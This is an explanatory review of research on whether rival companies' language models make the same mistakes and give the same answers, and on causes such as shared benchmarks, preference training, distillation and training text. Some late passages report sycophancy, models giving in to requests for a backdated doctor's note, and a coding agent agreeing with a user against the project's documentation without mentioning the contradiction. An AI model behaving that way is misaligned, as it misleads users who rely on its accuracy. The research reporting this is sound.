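Some of the errors that models share are correct answers that were marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that on seven questions from MMLU-Pro, at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option that was marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. These were only seven of more than 12,000 questions, so they can't explain much of the average agreement. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram. The models had all followed the same convention in chemistry.

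Models can also agree because they favour the same answer letter when they guess. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that, after allowing for overall skill, letter preference was the largest common pattern in 24 models' results. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

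More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, its agreement with another model on errors was about 5.5 points higher. Two models from the same company agreed only 2.2 points more than two from different companies. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, sharing a company was associated with the larger increase, 6.6 points compared with 1.4 for accuracy.

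Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using the probabilities that models give to each option. They defined the agreement between two models as

observed = average over questions of Σ p_1(o) × p_2(o)

chance = a_1a_2 + (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2) / (k − 1)

Here p_1(o) and p_2(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, a_1 and a_2 are the average probabilities they give to the right answer, and k is the number of options. If both models give the right answer an average probability of 60% on ten-option questions, chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/9, or about 0.38. An observed agreement of 0.60 would then be about 36% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

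Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BBH. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubted that difficulty explained the trend. But their formula for chance agreement assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the options, so when models choose the same tempting wrong answer, it counts that as similarity between them.

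Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed how much this choice matters. (One of them, Nikhil Garg, had also worked on the study of the two leaderboards.) They used an equation from exam research:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, and a_i is how well the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability. The researchers treated each answer option as a separate item, so the equation allows for tempting wrong options as well as hard questions. When they added d_i, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

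This doesn't prove that the models are independent. When Jo and colleagues ran the calculation on OpenAI's models alone, even those seemed unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training data. The equation had treated mistakes these models shared as a sign that the questions were hard. The similarity appeared only after the researchers added other companies' models for comparison. The method can therefore completely miss a similarity shared by all the models in a dataset.

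On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Jo and colleagues found two groups of models that didn't match any difference in subject knowledge. The groups seemed to follow the models' origins, such as a common family, contributor or development process. The researchers concluded that the similarity within these groups was real, but they couldn't determine whether the same was true for HELM.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for tempting wrong answers in another way. Tieman and Markou put every question in ten benchmarks to 38 models five times, and used the other 36 models' answers to judge how tempting each wrong answer was for a given pair. Some agreement beyond chance remained, from about 0.09 for the pairs whose writing was least alike to 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike. These figures cover questions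 that either model got wrong, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.40 on HELM. The chance baseline also uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the remaining agreement may come from questions that are hard for every model.

Tieman and Markou measured likeness in writing with a file-compression program, which can save more space by compressing two texts together if they contain similar sequences. They also measured how close the models' answers were in meaning, but the excess was almost the same for the pairs with the most similar meanings (0.141) as for the least similar (0.139). Models that express similar ideas in ordinary writing therefore don't necessarily make the same mistakes on a test.

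Direct comparisons of leading companies' models provide less evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and accounts for the models' preferences for certain answer letters. In one comparison, both models were wrong on only 12 questions, too few to establish that they shared errors more often than expected by chance.

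In a larger comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasts. Correlations this high could arise even if the models' forecasts were unrelated, because the study defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, if half the events happen and two forecasters independently pick random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.25, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts 0.0625. The forecasters' errors then have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8.

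### Similar answers to open questions

Models can also give similar responses to questions with no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 models each answer 100 requests from real conversations, 50 times per request. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for a description of a phone case, for example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

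Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 10% to 20%. But two answers to the same request will be more alike anyway, because both have to cover the same subject, such as phone cases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated answers aren't a matched baseline.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. One answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 70% to 72%, close to the bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range for different models.

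The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data were still more alike than the different-idea pairs, with 61% having a similarity above 80%, compared with 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs. However, the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so the difference may be smaller for answers from different companies' models.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time. About 80% of the 750 answers used a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the answers could accurately reflect human writing. The researchers tried to collect answers from people for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of those they received.

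Simple requests produce even clearer examples. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick a word, and 27 of them said "serendipity" at least once in four tries. Asked for a tree, the models answered oak 94% of the time. No well-known benchmark rewards these choices, so shared tests are an unlikely direct cause. The answers aren't wrong either, and they show only that models from different companies can make the same arbitrary choice.

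### From shared tests to shared faults

Five things would have to be true for shared tests to give rival companies' models the same faults. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Companies face the same tests | Strong: their launch announcements overlap, and most have models on Arena |
| Scores influence development | Partial: there are clear cases, such as Meta's version of Llama 4 for Arena, but the usual size of the influence is unknown |
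| Scores reward the fault | Strong for guessing, good for length and mixed for flattery |
| The fault is in every company's models | Good for the kind of fault, but the rates differ widely |
| The fault would be rarer without the tests | No direct evidence |

When people choose answers that share a fault, training can reward that fault too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in reward models to features that were more common in the answers people chose than in those they rejected. When the researchers trained reward models further on examples designed to correct this, the models' average miscalibration fell by 6.9%. AI judges can add other biases. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that GPT-4, unlike human raters, favours emojis and links.

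A shared preference can also bring two companies' models closer together. In the standard form of preference training, developers reward preferred answers but penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. The best result under that rule is

final odds = starting odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters choose longer answers 60% of the time, so the preference odds are 1.5, and β is 0.1. If one company's model starts out giving the longer answer half the time, it will end up doing so 98% of the time. A rival's model that starts at 30% will end up at 96%. The two models began 20 points apart and finished only 2 points apart.

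*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves that RLHF can eliminate a minority preference even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. But this doesn't require a public leaderboard, because the raters could be a company's own staff as easily as Arena's voters.

Tests scored by AI judges could push models towards the same mistakes, unlike tests scored with an answer key. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the right answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues attributed a similar result to judges accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves. If several companies tuned their models to score well with the same judge, the models could learn its errors. Neither group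 tested whether this has happened.

To get the missing evidence for the last step, researchers would have to compare these models with ones that weren't exposed to the tests. They could also look at timing. If a benchmark makes models alike, rival companies' models should start to converge after it becomes popular, mainly on tasks that resemble it. The trend Goel and colleagues found doesn't show this, because they sorted models by accuracy and used only well-known tests.

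### Other explanations for the likeness

Overlapping training text is the most natural explanation for identical mistakes. If it is correct, models should share errors on subjects that no benchmark covers, and some of the similarity should appear before post-training. The similarities should also differ between languages. Parikh found this when he asked models for a word in 44 languages. They often gave the word for "cat" in Japanese and Polish, and "sky" in Persian and Malay. "Serendipity" was the most common answer only in English.

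*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about 300 writing systems. The models tended to credit scripts with the same features too often, such as recording sounds, and their error patterns had an average correlation of 0.907 between models. The study attributes this to shared training text, which is plausible for such an obscure subject, but it could also have happened because one model learned from another's answers.

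Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for similarities between models before post-training. They found that training on example replies could reveal or amplify similarities in models' answers but not introduce them, and that prompting alone could make pretrained models give as narrow a range of answers as finished chatbots. This suggests that much of the similarity begins in pretraining, before companies train their models on votes or test scores.

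Post-training can still make models more alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares two openly documented sets of models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The distance in meaning between their answers fell from 0.252 after training on example replies to 0.172 after preference training, and to 0.164 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some differences in form grew, however. Both sets come from the Allen Institute for AI, which may have used similar preference data for them, so rival companies' models might converge less.

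Post-training also narrows some developers' models more than others. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports how many different kinds of answer models gave when asked 200 questions ten times each. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B averaged 9.3 kinds per question before post-training and 3.6 after, while a post-trained model from Mistral averaged 7.9. These figures measure variety within each model rather than similarity between models.

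A second explanation is that companies train models on other models' outputs, a practice called distillation. If so, the copying model should resemble its source more than other models, and it may give the source's name as its own. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes a test that used trick prompts to expose inconsistencies in how models described their identity, and compared their answers. Most models showed high levels of apparent distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. But similar answers can have other causes, and a model can pick up a rival's name from web pages that quote the rival's chatbot.

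Companies may also hire the same contractors to write example replies or choose between answers. If so, their models should reflect the contractors' tastes, and a model's style should change when its company switches contractors. None of the studies described here tested this, and companies rarely disclose which contractors worked on which model. Different contractors might also teach the same habits. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to choose the more typical of two answers even when both are equally correct.

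Similar designs could also make models alike. Kim and colleagues found that models on the Open LLM Leaderboard agreed on errors 7.6 points more often when they had the same base architecture. However, open models that share an architecture are often built from the same pretrained model, so they have also learned from the same text. Goel and colleagues compared models with an unusual design called Mamba and concluded that changing the design alone may not make models' mistakes less similar.

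The last rival cause, common user demand, is the hardest to separate from shared tests, because Arena's voters are users too. If customers everywhere like long, warm and confident answers, companies will learn this from their own ratings and sales. If demand is the cause, models for different customers should differ even when their developers report the same benchmarks, and closing Arena would change little. The flattering GPT-4o update shows that private ratings alone can produce flattery. Demand can explain a shared style well, but it doesn't easily explain why two models would give the same wrong birth date for a composer, since customers have no preference for that particular error.

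### Where companies' models differ

Models from companies that face the same tests often have different rates of the same fault, which suggests that shared tests don't strongly force models into the same behaviour. In Artificial Analysis' October 2026 results, hallucination rates ranged from 4% for one of Google's models to about 70% for one of Anthropic's. Two current OpenAI models also differed by a factor of four in severe sycophancy, and GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than the older o4-mini.

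Parikh found large differences in how models respond to a user who wants agreement. He asked 45 models about choices with no wrong answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Adding "right?" to a statement raised one model's rate of agreement by 32 percentage points and lowered another's by the same amount. Older models in the GPT, Claude and Qwen families agreed more when he added the word, while newer ones agreed less. Rival companies' models were therefore changing in the same way, by becoming less prone to a kind of flattery. But all 45 models shared a weakness, agreeing more often when the user added "maybe?" instead.

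In another of Parikh's tests, a user pressured the model, for example by begging for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. The way models resisted varied by company rather than release date. Anthropic's were more likely to acknowledge the user's feelings and suggest an alternative, while Google's cited their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model.

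Coding agents, which edit software with little supervision, differed even more sharply. Parikh had a user insist on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Over six such replies, OpenAI's Codex went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction every time, while Anthropic's Claude Code never did so. The test is small, but such opposite results show that companies competing on the same public scores still have a lot of freedom in how their models behave.

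### What buyers can still learn

A buyer can still choose between vendors if all their models have the same fault at different rates. Suppose three models invent details in 2%, 4% and 10% of medical summaries. A hospital would need to check about 130 summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 10%. It would need about 1,100 from each to detect the difference between 2% and 4%.

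Competition can also reduce the fault if buyers measure error rates, because a vendor with a 10% rate can lose sales to one with a 2% rate. A public ranking that leaves the fault out makes this harder, since every buyer has to run its own tests.

Buying a second model to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and a user accepts an answer only when both give it. If their errors are independent and each wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, only about 0.4% of the accepted answers will be wrong. If instead half of each model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong, and they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, about 3.4% of the accepted answers will be wrong, more than eight times the share.

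*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of how shared errors can limit the benefit of combining models. When several of the 15 models it covers got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was an attractive one. The majority answer from all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote couldn't identify which one.

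Shared errors can also affect people who never chose a model. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75^20). With the models, about 20% got none. Many of those applicants may have been poor fits whom careful recruiters would also have rejected. The harm falls on good applicants whom several models underrate for the same reason, because applying to another employer may not get them a fresh judgment.

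If a buyer wants a second model to check the first, the second model's own error rate can therefore matter less than how many of the first model's mistakes it catches. A hospital could compare candidates by having doctors find 100 mistakes in the first model's summaries and counting how many each candidate flags. It should also count false alarms, since a model that flags every summary would catch all the mistakes but save the doctors no work.
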